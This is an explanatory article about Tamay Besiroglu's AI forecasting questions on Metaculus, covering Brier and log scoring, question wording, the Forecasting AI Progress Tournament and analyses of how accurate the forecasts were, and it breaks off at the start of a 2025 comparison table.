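# Tamay Besiroglu's AI forecasting questions at Metaculus, 2019–2021

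## What did Besiroglu do at Metaculus, and which forecasts were Besiroglu's own?

In 2022 the researcher Tamay Besiroglu helped found Epoch AI, which collects data on trends in machine learning. Before that, Besiroglu led strategy at Metaculus, a website where members of the public forecast events and earn scores for accuracy. Besiroglu wrote questions for the site about the output, funding and prospects of AI research, and judged contests among its users. In December 2020, Besiroglu announced a tournament on AI progress with $50,000 in prizes.

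Besiroglu, whose Metaculus username is Tamay, wrote a question asking how many AI papers would appear on the preprint server arXiv in 2019 (Tamay, 2019). A forecast of 27,400 and a result of 27,050 appear beside Besiroglu's name, so the forecast is easy to mistake for Besiroglu's own. It came from 42 users of the site, who may or may not have included Besiroglu.

### How a question works

The physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright launched Metaculus in 2015. Under its current rules, any logged-in user can propose a question. The author writes the criteria that will decide the answer, which must be precise enough for readers to agree, before and after the event, on whether the outcome meets them. Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question and suggests asking instead for the country's score in the Freedom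 in the World report for 2050. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit them, and Metaculus warns authors that it takes "a free hand" in doing so. The named author of a published question may therefore not have written all of its wording.

Users then forecast by giving a probability on a yes/no question, or by drawing a curve that spreads probability over the possible values on a range question, such as the number of AI papers. Metaculus combines these forecasts into the community prediction, a median that gives recent forecasts more weight. Since June 2017 it has also computed the Metaculus prediction, which takes users' track records into account and on average does better than the median, according to Wikipedia's *Metaculus* article. Once the outcome is clear, Metaculus resolves the question by ruling yes or no, entering the value, or declaring the question ambiguous if the criteria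 don't settle the matter.

### How the scores work

The Brier score is the mean squared error of a set of yes/no forecasts. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* gives the formula as (1/N) Σ (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. If a user gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to another that does not, the squared errors are 0.2² = 0.04 and 0.3² = 0.09, and their mean is 0.065. A perfect record scores 0, and a user who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Lower is better, although Metaculus put a minus sign in front on an older page about its scoring, so that higher was better.

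The log score depends only on the probability that the user gave to the outcome that occurred. For yes/no questions, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the formula log₂(p / 0.5), which compares that probability, p, with a 50% guess. A user who gives an event an 80% chance scores log₂(1.6) = +0.68 if it happens and log₂(0.4) = −1.32 if it doesn't, because the user gave only 20% to that outcome.

| Forecast for "yes" | Brier, if yes | Brier, if no | Log score (base 2), if yes | Log score (base 2), if no |
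|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 | +0.68 | −1.32 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 | +0.85 | −2.32 |
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.98 | +0.99 | −5.64 |

Both scores are "proper", which means that users do best on average by stating what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 80% likely can expect a log score of +0.28 if they forecast 80%, +0.21 if they forecast 90%, and −0.34 if they forecast 99%. The two scores differ mainly in how heavily they penalize overconfidence. The log score penalizes a wrong forecast at 99% more than twice as heavily as one at 90%, while the Brier score penalizes it only slightly more.

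Metaculus has changed the base of the logarithm, but base 2 is the right one for the period when Besiroglu was writing questions. The points that ranked users until late 2023 used base 2. So did the tournament leaderboards, from their introduction in April 2021 until Metaculus (2022) moved them to the natural logarithm on 6 April 2022. The base does not affect who ranks above whom. A natural-log score is the base-2 score multiplied by 0.693, so the 80% forecast would earn +0.47 or −0.92 with the natural logarithm.

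On a range question, the score uses the height of the user's curve at the outcome instead of a probability. If the curve is four times as high there as a flat guess over the whole range, the score relative to that guess is log₂(4) = 2. Metaculus used three invented forecasters of the next year's GDP to show that the closest central estimate can get the worst score. Their central estimates are 1.4, 2.5 and 2.4, and the outcome is 2.0. The forecaster at 2.4 scores worst because that curve is so narrow that it has almost no height at 2.0. Similarly, a crowd median of 27,400 papers is about 1% off a result of 27,050, but the log score also depends on how wide the crowd's curve was.

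### The job and its dates

When Epoch AI introduced its founding team, it wrote that Besiroglu had "led strategy for Metaculus". It also listed research at MIT's Future Tech Lab, consulting for the UK government and work at the Future of Humanity Institute. It gave no dates for any of these roles, and searches have found no reliable source for when the Metaculus job began or ended.

Dated pages narrow the period of Besiroglu's work somewhat. In January 2019 Metaculus was running a separate site for AI questions, the AI subdomain. *The AI Fermi Prize* (jacobklagerros, 2019), a notice on that site, offered $400 and $200 every two weeks to the two best commenters. It listed Jacob Lagerros and Ben Goldhaber as contacts and did not mention Besiroglu. The earliest question found under Besiroglu's username opened on 9 August 2019. In it, Tamay (2019) asked what share of that year's AI papers on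 arXiv would fall in the category for language research. Since any user can propose a question, this is weak evidence of a staff role.

The evidence from 2020 is firmer. In January, Metaculus offered money for the most useful comments on its animal welfare questions. Its notice, *The Bentham prize*, named Besiroglu as one of three judges, with Daniel Filan and Pablo Stafforini. Wikipedia credits the notice to Besiroglu and dates it to 15 January. A month later, Metaculus announced a series of prizes for forecasting the COVID-19 outbreak, named after the Wuhan doctor who had been among the first to warn of it. The user Tamay wrote the notice, *Li Wenliang prize series*, which listed the same username among the judges of two of the prizes. Wikipedia also credits this notice to Tamay Besiroglu, which ties the username to the person.

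In December 2020 Besiroglu announced the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament, whose first round opened on 9 December, according to Metaculus' *Contests*. The work that can be dated therefore runs from August 2019 to December 2020, though the job may have begun earlier or ended later. In nearly all of this work, Besiroglu was an organiser who wrote questions, judged other people's contributions and recruited forecasters.

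### Why the author is not the forecaster

A question's author influences how well the crowd forecasts, partly by choosing the subject. A quantity that has followed a smooth trend for years is easier to predict than a sudden breakthrough. The background information also helps forecasters. On a question about enrolment in university machine-learning courses, for example, one user fitted a straight line to "the data given" and read off a range of 4.8% to 6.0%. If the crowd does well, the author deserves some credit for a clear question and good data, but the result is no evidence that the author would have made the same forecast or agreed with it. A poor crowd forecast doesn't count against the author either, since the author may have disagreed with it.

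In December 2019, a user called AABoyles forecast how many free countries there would be in 2028, starting from what the user called "Tamay's spreadsheet". A straight-line projection from it gave about 102, but AABoyles found this much too optimistic and settled on about 90. The 102 figure is not good evidence of Besiroglu's own forecast, because AABoyles had modified the spreadsheet first, and a person can share past data without believing that the trend will continue.

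Metaculus lists the questions a user has written separately from the user's predictions. The profile page of a user named Sylvain, for example, listed 3,187 predictions on 1,045 questions, a rank of 18th, and 34 active questions that Sylvain had written. Searches have found no similar page for Besiroglu, and no rank, score or posted predictions. Besiroglu may still have forecast on the site. Users could choose to post a prediction as a comment, so one of Besiroglu's may be in a comment thread.

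Metaculus published the top 100 players in the first Li Wenliang tournament, which ran from February to June 2020, and "Tamay" is not among them. Besiroglu either did not take part or finished below the player in 100th place, who had 280 points. Judging the prize series evidently did not keep people from forecasting, since Daniel Filan, a fellow judge, came 24th with 1,190 points.

Even a rank, if one came to light, would be an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a high rank could reflect a great deal of participation as well as skill. Under the points system, each user's score on a yes/no question had two components. One was the log score above, multiplied by a factor that grew with the number of forecasters. The other was a bet against every other user. The formula in the site's FAQ gives a factor of 45 + 15 log₂(1 + 42/30), or about 64, for a question with 42 forecasters. An 80% forecast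 that stood for the whole life of the question would earn about 43 points if right and lose about 85 if wrong, before the bet. The blog Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* column reported a dispute over this system in 2021. The critics accepted that it rewarded honest probabilities, but they complained that on many questions a user could gain points even with a forecast that proved as wrong as possible, so anyone who wanted a high total had a reason to forecast on all of them.

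### What Besiroglu predicted in public

Besiroglu made two dated remarks about the course of AI, both outside Metaculus. They don't include probabilities, so they can't be given a Brier or log score, but they can still be compared with what happened.

The earlier one dates from July 2019 and concerns Eric Drexler's theory that AI would develop as a broad collection of specialised services instead of a single general-purpose agent. Participants in an online discussion were asking what this theory implied about the next ten years. Besiroglu answered that if research into general-purpose systems stopped producing impressive progress, and if applying machine learning in specialised fields became more profitable, then "we'd soon see much more investment" in laboratories that focused on applications over basic research.

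The first of these conditions failed within about a year. OpenAI released GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, in 2020, and general-purpose systems have kept improving since. The prediction therefore never applied, and later events can neither confirm nor refute it. The money that has since gone into applied AI companies doesn't vindicate it, because general-purpose research was thriving at the same time. Metaculus treats conditional questions the same way today, annulling the forecast if the condition fails. Even if the condition had held, "soon" and "much more" would have been too vague for a moderator to rule on. It is also unclear whether Besiroglu was stating a personal expectation. The discussion was about what Drexler's theory would predict, and the remark may have been meant only as a sign to watch for.

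The second remark assessed a forecast by Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London. In July 2020 Jones argued in *Are We in an AI Overhang?* that companies could already build far more powerful systems than they had. Jones expected GPT-3 to trigger projects 100 times larger at companies such as Google and Facebook, "with timelines measured in months". In April 2021 Besiroglu replied that nine months had passed and no publicised effort had come close to 100 times GPT-3's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Besiroglu said the prediction therefore seemed to have been mistaken, but allowed that "measured in months" was ambiguous. Besiroglu also noted that some new models, including one from Google, had many times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) as GPT-3. A model can have far more parameters, though, without using proportionally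 more compute.

Besiroglu was right about this, and Jones agreed. Jones wrote that reality had "substantially undershot my fears", and regretted not having made more concrete predictions. Jones still thought there was a substantial chance of a model ten times larger within 18 months, but now considered a hundredfold increase in that time very unlikely. Later models also supported Besiroglu's view. Google's PaLM, one of the largest models of its day, appeared a year after this exchange and used roughly eight times GPT-3's training compute, going by the figures in the two models' papers. Models with a hundred times GPT-3's compute took years to arrive.

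The remark, however, is weak evidence of forecasting ability. Besiroglu was checking a prediction after the nine months were over, when anyone could look up the facts. The comment included no estimate of when a model of that size would appear, which was the harder question in April 2021.

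## What did the AI questions ask, and how were they written?

### The AI subdomain

In 2019 Metaculus' separate site for AI questions had at least five about training compute. Two asked for the most compute that any published AI system would have used in training by mid-2019 and by mid-2020. The other three asked whether, by 2024, there would have been a two-year interval in which that record failed to double, to grow eightfold, or to grow 32-fold. It is unclear who wrote them, and nothing ties them to Besiroglu.

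A small group of forecasters met online, apparently in spring 2019, to work on the growth questions. They first tested the wording by considering whether a clairvoyant who could see the whole future would be able to answer without asking what the questions meant. They found several points that she would need clarified.

The group had to define what counts as an experiment. A project to master a game can involve many training runs, which together may use far more compute than the final run. The group decided to count only the training of one particular system, excluding any earlier search for a good design or settings. The unit of compute was the petaflop/s-day, which is 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations.

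Numerical precision was another difficulty, since a chip can do more operations per second on 8-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones. The group adopted the method of OpenAI's 2018 analysis of compute trends, which counts each addition or multiplication as one operation, whatever the precision. One participant pointed out that researchers could then raise the count on the same hardware by switching to lower precision.

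The group also had to choose which date to use for a training run. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained for about ten months, so the start, end and publication of a run could fall in different intervals. The group chose the date of the first public announcement, which was easy to check, but a participant noted that developers often reveal their experiments one to three years late. Some developers never say how much compute they used. In those cases a rough estimate might be enough, or Metaculus might have to wait for more information or resolve the question as ambiguous.

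The growth questions were easy to misread even once their terms were settled. One participant looked at five two-year periods between 2012 and 2018 and found that the record had at least doubled in four of them, which suggests a 20% chance of failing to double in any one period. But the question would resolve "yes" if the record failed to double in any two-year interval up to 2024, so the chance of a "yes" had to be higher than 20%. Another forecaster assumed that hardware cost-effectiveness and spending would both double each year, so compute would grow fourfold in one year and 16-fold in two. Since 16 lies between 8 and 32, they put the chance of missing eightfold growth below 50% and the chance of missing 32-fold growth above 50%.

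### The questions under Besiroglu's name

At least six questions on the main Metaculus site name Tamay as their author. The one on the number of AI papers on arXiv, Tamay (2019), was open for forecasts from 12 August to 31 October. The answer depends on which arXiv categories count as AI. Besiroglu evidently meant more than the one called Artificial Intelligence, having asked three days earlier what percentage of the year's AI papers would be in Computation and Language, which arXiv lists separately. Metaculus also ran a question on whether Computation and Language would overtake computer vision, but its author is unknown.

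A similar question from the RAND Forecasting Initiative (2020), another forecasting site, fully defines which papers count. A paper counts if it has any of five arXiv labels: artificial intelligence, computer vision, computation and language, machine learning or robotics. The word "any" avoids double counting, since a paper can have several labels and adding up the five categories would count some papers more than once.

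In October 2020 Besiroglu wrote two questions about benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare their models. *Which language modelling benchmark will be most popular in the calendar year* (Tamay, 2020) asked about 2022. Four days later, *Which image classification benchmark will be most popular in the calendar year* (Tamay, 2020) asked the same question about image recognition. The natural answer to each is a name, but users had to forecast a number, so Besiroglu had apparently numbered the candidates. This format suits the questions poorly, because if half the forecasters expect benchmark 1 and half expect benchmark 5, the median could fall on benchmark 3, which none of them expects.

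Besiroglu's *In the year ending on November 2nd, 2020, will the total worldwide…* (2019) asked whether non-governmental funding for social science research on AI and automation would exceed $100 million. Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous, possibly because of its wording.

Besiroglu's *Will AI progress surprise us by predictions of AGI jumping sharply?* has the most unusual criteria. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine that can do a wide range of tasks at least as well as people. Besiroglu had to define "surprise" in a way that a moderator could check. He used an earlier Metaculus question about whether machines will match human experts in physics, mathematics and computer science. AI progress counts as a surprise if the odds of a "yes" to that earlier question at least triple within any two months, in both the community prediction and the Metaculus prediction. *Will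 AI progress surprise Metaculus?*, a play-money market on the betting site Manifold, reproduces these criteria.

The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p), so a forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5. Tripling the odds gives 4.5, a probability of 4.5/5.5, or 81.8%. A forecast that started at 10% would only have to reach 25%. Unlike a rule based on percentage points, the same odds rule works near 0% and near 100%, where a forecast has little room to move in one direction.

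This definition measures a change of opinion, which can differ from a jump in progress. Forecasters who already expected a breakthrough would hardly change their forecasts when it came, while an inattentive crowd might revise its forecast sharply after months of steady advances. The two-month limit also excludes large shifts that happen gradually. If the odds doubled smoothly every two months, a forecast of 10% would reach 88% within a year, and the question would still not resolve as "yes".

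The question may also be older than the others. It is number 1394 on the site, while the arXiv question from August 2019 is number 3028. If Metaculus numbers questions in the order users create them, Besiroglu was writing for the site before August 2019.

### The tournament

Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, commissioned a much larger set of forecasts from Metaculus in 2019, according to Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023). Open Philanthropy also recommended a $121,124 contract with the forecasting company Hypermind to collaborate on the project. Metaculus and Hypermind ran the questions in parallel, and nobody could compete on both sites.

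The project became the Forecasting AI Progress Tournament, which Besiroglu announced in December 2020. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress* (2020), the aim was to collect a large dataset of forecasts over different periods, which Metaculus could use to train models that combine forecasts better. The tournament had three rounds of about 30 questions each.

| Round | Open for forecasts | Typical horizon | Prizes |
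|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum Likelihood | mid-December 2020 to mid-February 2021 | 6 months | $7,000 |
| Hill Climbing | mid-January to mid-March 2021 | 12 months | $9,000 |
| Deep Learning | mid-February to mid-April 2021 | 24 months | $7,500 |

A further $20,000 went to the best forecasters across all three rounds, and $6,500 to essay writers. Participants had to answer every question in a round to qualify for a forecasting prize. Metaculus averaged scores over the time a question was open, which rewarded forecasting early and updating often. But each round closed after two months, so forecasters on a two-year question could not update on anything that happened in the last 22 months.

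Some questions ran much longer, including one that asked for the number of reinforcement learning papers on arXiv up to January 2031. These long-range questions didn't affect anyone's ranking, because Metaculus would award the prizes before the answers were known. Participants still had to answer them. Metaculus explained in a notice headed *Forecasting AI Progress* that it wanted to compare accuracy over short and long periods. However, a participant could satisfy the rule with a careless guess without losing any prize money.

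The cutoff date for scored questions is less clear. Metaculus told participants in the first round that questions running past about mid-February 2022 would not count. That would have excluded the two-year questions in the Deep Learning round, which had its own prizes, so Metaculus presumably moved the cutoff.

The Dreyfus Prize, an essay award, gave people another reason to take the long-range questions seriously. Metaculus invited analyses that combined the tournament's forecasts into a view of AI's long-term future, and entrants did not have to make forecasts themselves. One entry, Metaculus' *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, addressed the same problem as Besiroglu's AGI question with a simpler measure, whether an advance came sooner than the crowd had predicted. For example, when DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, the crowd still expected this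 to take six more months. The essay describes its own method as "extremely simplistic".

### The four types of question

The tournament had 111 questions, which Prieto sorts into four types. Of the 69 that had resolved unambiguously by June 2023, 32 were about benchmarks, 17 about publication counts, 10 about compute and 10 about economics.

In a benchmark question, forecasters predict the state of the art, meaning the best published result, on a given date. Metaculus (2020) asked what the top score would be in June 2021 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. These questions have precise answers, but a test can become too easy, because once a model reaches 99% accuracy, only one percentage point of progress is left to forecast.

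Metaculus also used composite indices, which combine performance on multiple tests into a single number. Metaculus' *What will the value of the herein defined Image Classification Performance Index* (2020) asks for the index's value on 14 December 2026. Forecasters could spread their probability over values from 120 to 350, so the index is not a plain average of accuracy percentages and can rise further than a score on a single test. A companion index covered object detection, the task of locating things in an image. A drawback of such indices is that forecasters have to understand how they are calculated as well as the research behind them.

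Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) returned to the subdomain's question about the largest training run. Other compute questions were about the price and performance of graphics chips, or the TOP500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Nearly all the publication questions asked how many papers on some branch of machine learning would appear on arXiv by a certain date, including the reinforcement learning question that runs to 2031 (Metaculus, 2020). The economic questions included ones about the market value of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and the weight of technology and communications companies in the S&P 500 share index.

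Prieto doubts that all of these are informative about AI. Supercomputers on the TOP500 list mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the fastest have no graphics chips, the usual hardware for training AI. The number of papers in a six-month period may depend more on conference deadlines than on growth in the field.

### Who wrote the tournament questions?

An institutional account, MetaculusOutlooks, is listed as the author of the tournament questions. Besiroglu could plausibly have contributed, having announced the tournament and led strategy at Metaculus. The subjects also match earlier questions by Besiroglu, who had asked about arXiv papers in 2019 and about benchmarks only two months before the first round opened.

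Besiroglu did not choose the subjects of the questions alone, because Open Philanthropy's contract listed four themes (hardware, benchmarks, research trends and economic impact) that match the four types of question. The tournament also had a six-member advisory board, which included Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell of OpenAI and Saurabh Mishra, who managed Stanford's AI Index, but not Besiroglu. Without a record of who drafted each question, crediting any particular tournament question to him would be a mistake.

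### Two problems with wording

Metaculus declared the funding question ambiguous in February 2023, more than two years after the period it covered, so its 111 forecasters got no answer. No explanation for the ruling is known, but the clairvoyant from the workshop would have needed several points clarified. The clairvoyant would have had to ask whether a study of factory robots and wages counts as research on AI and automation or as ordinary labour economics, and whether a foundation's promise of $10 million over five years counts entirely in the year it is announced. It was also unclear how to treat a university that receives both public and private money. Even with those answers, somebody would have had to add up private grants from around the world. The arXiv question was much less likely to run into these problems because one public database held everything needed to settle it.

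Besiroglu's two benchmark questions from October 2020, one on image classification and one on language, are almost identical. Metaculus found an answer to the first but declared the second ambiguous, which suggests that clear wording isn't always enough to make a question resolvable. Perhaps only image researchers had an obvious favourite benchmark.

The other problem arose in the tournament, over a benchmark called WikiText-103, which tests how well a model predicts the next word in Wikipedia articles. Results are measured in perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 15 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words. Metaculus (2020) asked what the best result would be by each of several dates, but put an important restriction on how qualifying models could be trained in the fine print.

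That condition made a large difference. In 2019 Nvidia's Megatron-LM, which was trained on a lot of extra text, reached a perplexity of 10.8, compared with a previous best of 15.8. Papers with Code, a popular website that ranked published results, included models that broke the condition, so forecasters who relied on its ranking could start from the wrong number. Several struggled in the comments to work out the right one.

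By February 2021 Metaculus had made the restriction on extra training data much easier to notice. The title of a new WikiText-103 question ended with "amongst models not trained on extra data" (Metaculus, 2021). Several other benchmark questions in the same round used the same phrase in their titles, while one on object detection specified "all models". Forecasters now knew which results counted, but they still had to check how each model had been trained.

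## How did the questions resolve, and how accurate were the forecasts?

### Two of Besiroglu's questions

Metaculus (2019) shows a median forecast of 27,360 papers on Besiroglu's 2019 arXiv question, only 310 above the result of 27,050. The crowd gave about a 50% chance that the result would fall between 24,780 and 29,890, its 25th and 75th percentiles. It therefore saw roughly an even chance of missing by 2,500 papers or more, so coming this close took some luck. The question was also fairly easy because it stayed open until 31 October, when forecasters could already look up most of the year's papers.

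*How many FLOPS will be used to train GPT-4* (Tamay, 2022), a later and harder question, concerned a model that OpenAI had not yet released. The crowd's median forecast was 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations, and the result was 2.1 × 10²⁵, about 1.6 times as many. The result is an outside estimate because OpenAI never published the number.

Two results are too few to support a general judgement. The larger samples cover AI questions by many authors.

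### AI questions up to 2021

In July 2021 Charles Dillon, a volunteer for the research group Rethink Priorities, examined 259 Metaculus questions about AI, including 90 that appeared only on the AI subdomain. Dillon could use 64 that had resolved, and for each took the community prediction a quarter of the way through the question's lifetime, because late forecasts can look impressive when the answer is already almost certain.

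Of the 64 questions, 41 asked whether some development would happen by a given date. The crowd's median probabilities add up to about 17.5 expected developments, but only 11 happened. If the probabilities had been right and the questions independent, there would have been about a 2.5% chance of 11 or fewer happening. The questions were not independent, since a slow period in AI research could affect many of them at once, so Dillon treated the result as weak evidence that the crowd expected too many developments. The typical question also had a horizon of only 77 days.

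The crowd's Brier score on yes/no questions was 0.2027, better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Always answering 27%, the share of the 41 developments that happened, would have scored 0.196, though nobody knew that share in advance. The comparison suggests that the crowd's bias towards "yes" worsened its score about as much as its ability to tell likely developments from unlikely ones improved it.

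The forecasts did worse on numeric questions. Only 2 of 16 results fell in the middle half of the crowd's forecast distribution, where about 8 would be expected. Well-calibrated forecasts would do that badly about 0.2% of the time, again assuming independence. Eight results pointed to faster or riskier progress than the crowd expected and eight to the opposite, so the main fault was overconfidence. Both results in the middle half were counts of research papers, and one may have come from Besiroglu's arXiv question.

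The remaining seven questions were about when something would happen, and six of those events came early. This is weak evidence of fast progress, because 34 similar questions were still unresolved, and questions about events that happen early resolve first.

Dillon's sample also lacked results for overdue questions that nobody had resolved. Someone who had written many unresolved AI questions, whom Dillon did not name, told Dillon of a plan to resolve up to 40 overdue ones on the subdomain within weeks. Eighteen months later, Dillon added that this had not happened. People may be more likely to notice that an event has happened than that a deadline has passed without it. If so, a large share of the overdue questions would resolve "no", and the crowd's bias towards "yes" would be worse than it looks.

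Metaculus published its own analysis in 2023, after another analyst had given the crowd a Brier score of 0.237 (lower is better) on some of the AI questions and described this as near chance. On the 64 yes/no questions that had resolved by then, the community prediction scored 0.207 and the Metaculus prediction 0.182, compared with 0.25 for always answering 50%. For 88 numeric questions, Metaculus used a measure that averages the Brier score over every yes/no version of the question ("Will the value be below x?"). The community prediction scored 0.096 on this measure and the Metaculus prediction 0.103, both clearly better than the 0.172 that a flat guess would have scored.

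Surprisingly, the Metaculus prediction did slightly worse than the simple median on numeric questions. Peter Mühlbacher, one of the analysts, found a larger difference on the log score and attributed it to overconfidence. The algorithm makes forecasts more extreme, which makes them less accurate when the crowd is already overconfident. Prieto scored the Metaculus prediction, so this affects how to read the tournament results.

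### The tournament scores

Prieto scored the closing forecasts on the 69 tournament questions that had resolved and found a mean log score of 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all numeric questions on the site. If these scores are base 2, the tournament forecasts typically gave the actual outcome about 1.6 times the probability density that a flat guess would, compared with about 4.5 times for numeric questions across the site. About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat guess.

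In the discussion below Prieto's post, Mühlbacher objected that the comparison was unfair because many tournament questions closed more than a year before their answers were known, which was unusual for Metaculus. Prieto agreed that this was an important caveat. Prieto had found no link between the length of the wait and the score within the tournament, but the margin of error was wide enough to include a change of 0.002 points per day in either direction. That is about 0.7 points per year, which is as large as the mean score. The long wait could therefore explain part of the gap.

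Forecasts in the earlier subdomain series scored better. Prieto counted 34 resolved questions in that series, 11 numeric and 23 yes/no. The numeric questions had a mean log score of 1.766. The yes/no questions had a mean of 0.246, equivalent to giving the right answer a 59% chance every time. The subdomain's forecasters were a mix of top Metaculus users and AI safety experts, which may have helped. But they answered different questions, and 11 numeric questions is a small sample.

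A few extreme scores also have a large effect on the tournament average. Removing two questions about graphics cards, which scored −8.07 and −5.67, would raise the mean to 0.93, and removing two about the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which scored 6.82 and 5.34, would lower it to 0.54. The Atari scores are high partly because of the format. Both results equalled the lowest value that forecasters could choose, and the forecasts had a peak there. The median forecast for February 2023 was about 1.48 million points, 34 times the result of 43,791, yet the question had one of the best log scores in the tournament.

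### Which way the forecasts erred

The spreadsheet behind Prieto's analysis lists the quartiles of every forecast. A recount gives the following results, where "faster" means more progress than the middle half of the forecast covered.

| Type of question | Resolved | Faster | In the middle half | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 32 | 15 | 10 | 7 |
| Publications | 17 | 0 | 8 | 9 |
| Compute | 10 | 0 | 6 | 4 |
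| Economics | 10 | 0 | 7 | 3 |
| All | 69 | 15 | 31 | 23 |

In all, 31 of 69 results fell in the middle half, compared with an expected 34.5. Chance could easily produce a shortfall of that size, and the record is far better than the 2 of 16 that Dillon found. Two of the results outside the middle half missed it by 0.02 or less, and their forecasts scored almost 6 because they were narrow and nearly right.

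However, the total combines errors in opposite directions. All 15 results that beat the middle half of the forecasts came from benchmarks, ten of them image tests. Prieto's statistical tests showed no bias in the pooled forecasts, but the forecasts underestimated progress on benchmarks and overestimated compute and publications. Economics forecasts were also slightly too high, by an amount that chance could explain. Prieto put the probability that Metaculus really had underestimated benchmark progress at about 80%.

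### Why particular forecasts missed

COCO is a test in which models locate objects in photographs. Metaculus' *What will the state-of-the-art object detection performance on COCO be* (2021) asked for the best score in January 2022. The Metaculus prediction had a median of 58.9 and the community prediction 59.3, but the result was 63.3. Prieto saw no sudden jump in the trend that would explain the miss.

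Forecasters seem to have relied too heavily on the existing record. The middle half of the forecast for the same test in June 2021 ran only from 57.3 to 57.6, which left almost no room for a new paper to raise the record. Such a paper appeared about a month after the question closed, and the result was 58.7. Prieto noticed similar behaviour on an image segmentation test, where models label every pixel of a picture. As weeks passed without a new record, forecasters increasingly expected no change, although scores had trended upwards over several years.

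Forecasters made the opposite mistake on research papers, expecting rapid growth to continue. They forecast 9,582 language-processing papers for the year to mid-January 2022, 19% more than the 8,066 that appeared. The errors grew with the length of the period. For computer vision, language processing and reinforcement learning, the median forecasts were 6% to 13% too high over six months, 14% to 19% over one year and 20% to 23% over two. Assuming too high a growth rate would produce this pattern. These nine forecasts therefore largely share one mistake and should not count as nine separate failures.

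Apart from the Atari question, the largest error in percentage terms was on how much graphics performance a dollar would buy. The median forecast for January 2022 was 68.8 benchmark points per dollar, and the result was 23.2. Card prices had soared, which Prieto blamed on supply problems after the pandemic and demand from cryptocurrency miners. Both causes were temporary, and they also made the June 2021 forecast inaccurate.

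The forecasts for the largest training run were also too high, but both results fell within the middle 50% of the forecasts. For January 2022, the median forecast was 16,229 petaflop/s-days and the result was 13,542. Metaculus shows a similar community median for that date, about 16,980. For February 2023, the median forecast was 57,278 and the result was 31,713.

The second result depended heavily on timing. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 but did not announce it until March 2023, a month after the question's date. The estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations equals about 243,000 petaflop/s-days, more than four times the median forecast and about twice the 75th percentile. If OpenAI had announced the model a month earlier and Metaculus had accepted that estimate, the median forecast would have been far too low instead of too high.

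### Did the questions measure AI progress?

Prieto suggested that AI might be advancing surprisingly fast on well-defined tests while its wider effects lagged behind, but doubted whether some of the other measures had much to do with AI. The compute questions support this doubt, since six of the ten were about TOP500 supercomputers, two were about graphics cards, and only two were about AI training. Both AI training results fell in the middle half, and the four results below it were all about supercomputers or graphics cards. The finding that forecasters overestimated "compute" is therefore weak evidence of their views on AI training.

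Newer supercomputers don't make the TOP500 look any more relevant. In June 2026 the Chinese machine LineShine took first place with 2.198 exaflop/s, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). The news site IT-Online reports that it reached this speed without graphics chips, using only CPUs, the general-purpose processors found in ordinary computers.

Prieto's other specific concern was that conference deadlines might distort six-month paper counts. That can't explain why the crowd guessed too high, because the errors were larger over one and two years, which include complete conference cycles. The slowdown in growth was real, but it may be a poor guide to technical progress, since a single important paper can matter more than hundreds of minor ones.

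The economic questions have a similar weakness. The median forecast for Alphabet's market value in February 2023 was $1.84 trillion, but the actual value was $1.05 trillion. Share prices had slumped in 2022. The forecast was also ambitious, as it implied growth of about 12% a year from the value when the question closed.

Benchmarks are less reliable than Prieto's summary implies. The best qualifying score on SQuAD2.0, a reading-comprehension test, was 90.94 in both June 2021 and February 2023. On WikiSQL, which tests whether models can turn questions into database queries, it stayed at 87.80. Language models improved greatly in that period, which included the launch of ChatGPT. Researchers had probably lost interest in these older tests or stopped submitting results, so a forecaster who correctly expected AI to improve could still have been wrong about the scores.

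### Questions resolved later or still open

When Prieto finished the analysis, 42 tournament questions had no clear result. At least one has resolved since. Metaculus had asked forecasters to predict the best accuracy in December 2024 on miniImageNet, a test that gives models one example of each kind of image. The community median was 88.1%, and the result was 86.11%. Here too, the record had not changed since February 2023. No newer count of the unresolved questions is known.

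A separate question about the TOP500 has also resolved. In Metaculus' *What will the mean of the year-over-year growth rate of the sum*, 26 users forecast the average annual growth in the list's total performance over the three years to November 2023. Their median forecast was 51.4%. The result was 38%, just inside the middle half of the forecast distribution.

Several tournament questions are due to resolve on 13 December 2026. One is about the best accuracy on ImageNet, a large image-recognition test (Metaculus, 2020). The question on the image classification index is due the same day, and Metaculus shows a median forecast of 204, with the middle half from 176 to 247. The index rose only from about 121 to 129 between June 2021 and February 2023, so the median can be right only if progress has sped up considerably since then.

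Some questions are still open, and Metaculus has scheduled the final resolution on the largest training run for the end of 2030. Another long-range forecast already looks too high. In Metaculus' *What will the the performance be of the top-performing supercomputer (in exaFLOPS)* (2021), the median for June 2030 is 49.9 exaflop/s, about 23 times LineShine's speed. The top machine's speed only doubled between November 2022 and June 2026. Even the forecast's 25th percentile, 20.1 exaflop/s, would require a ninefold increase in four years.

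### A comparison with 2025

A more recent survey produced a different pattern of errors. AI Digest, a website about AI trends, collected forecasts from 421 people about the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI compared the median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
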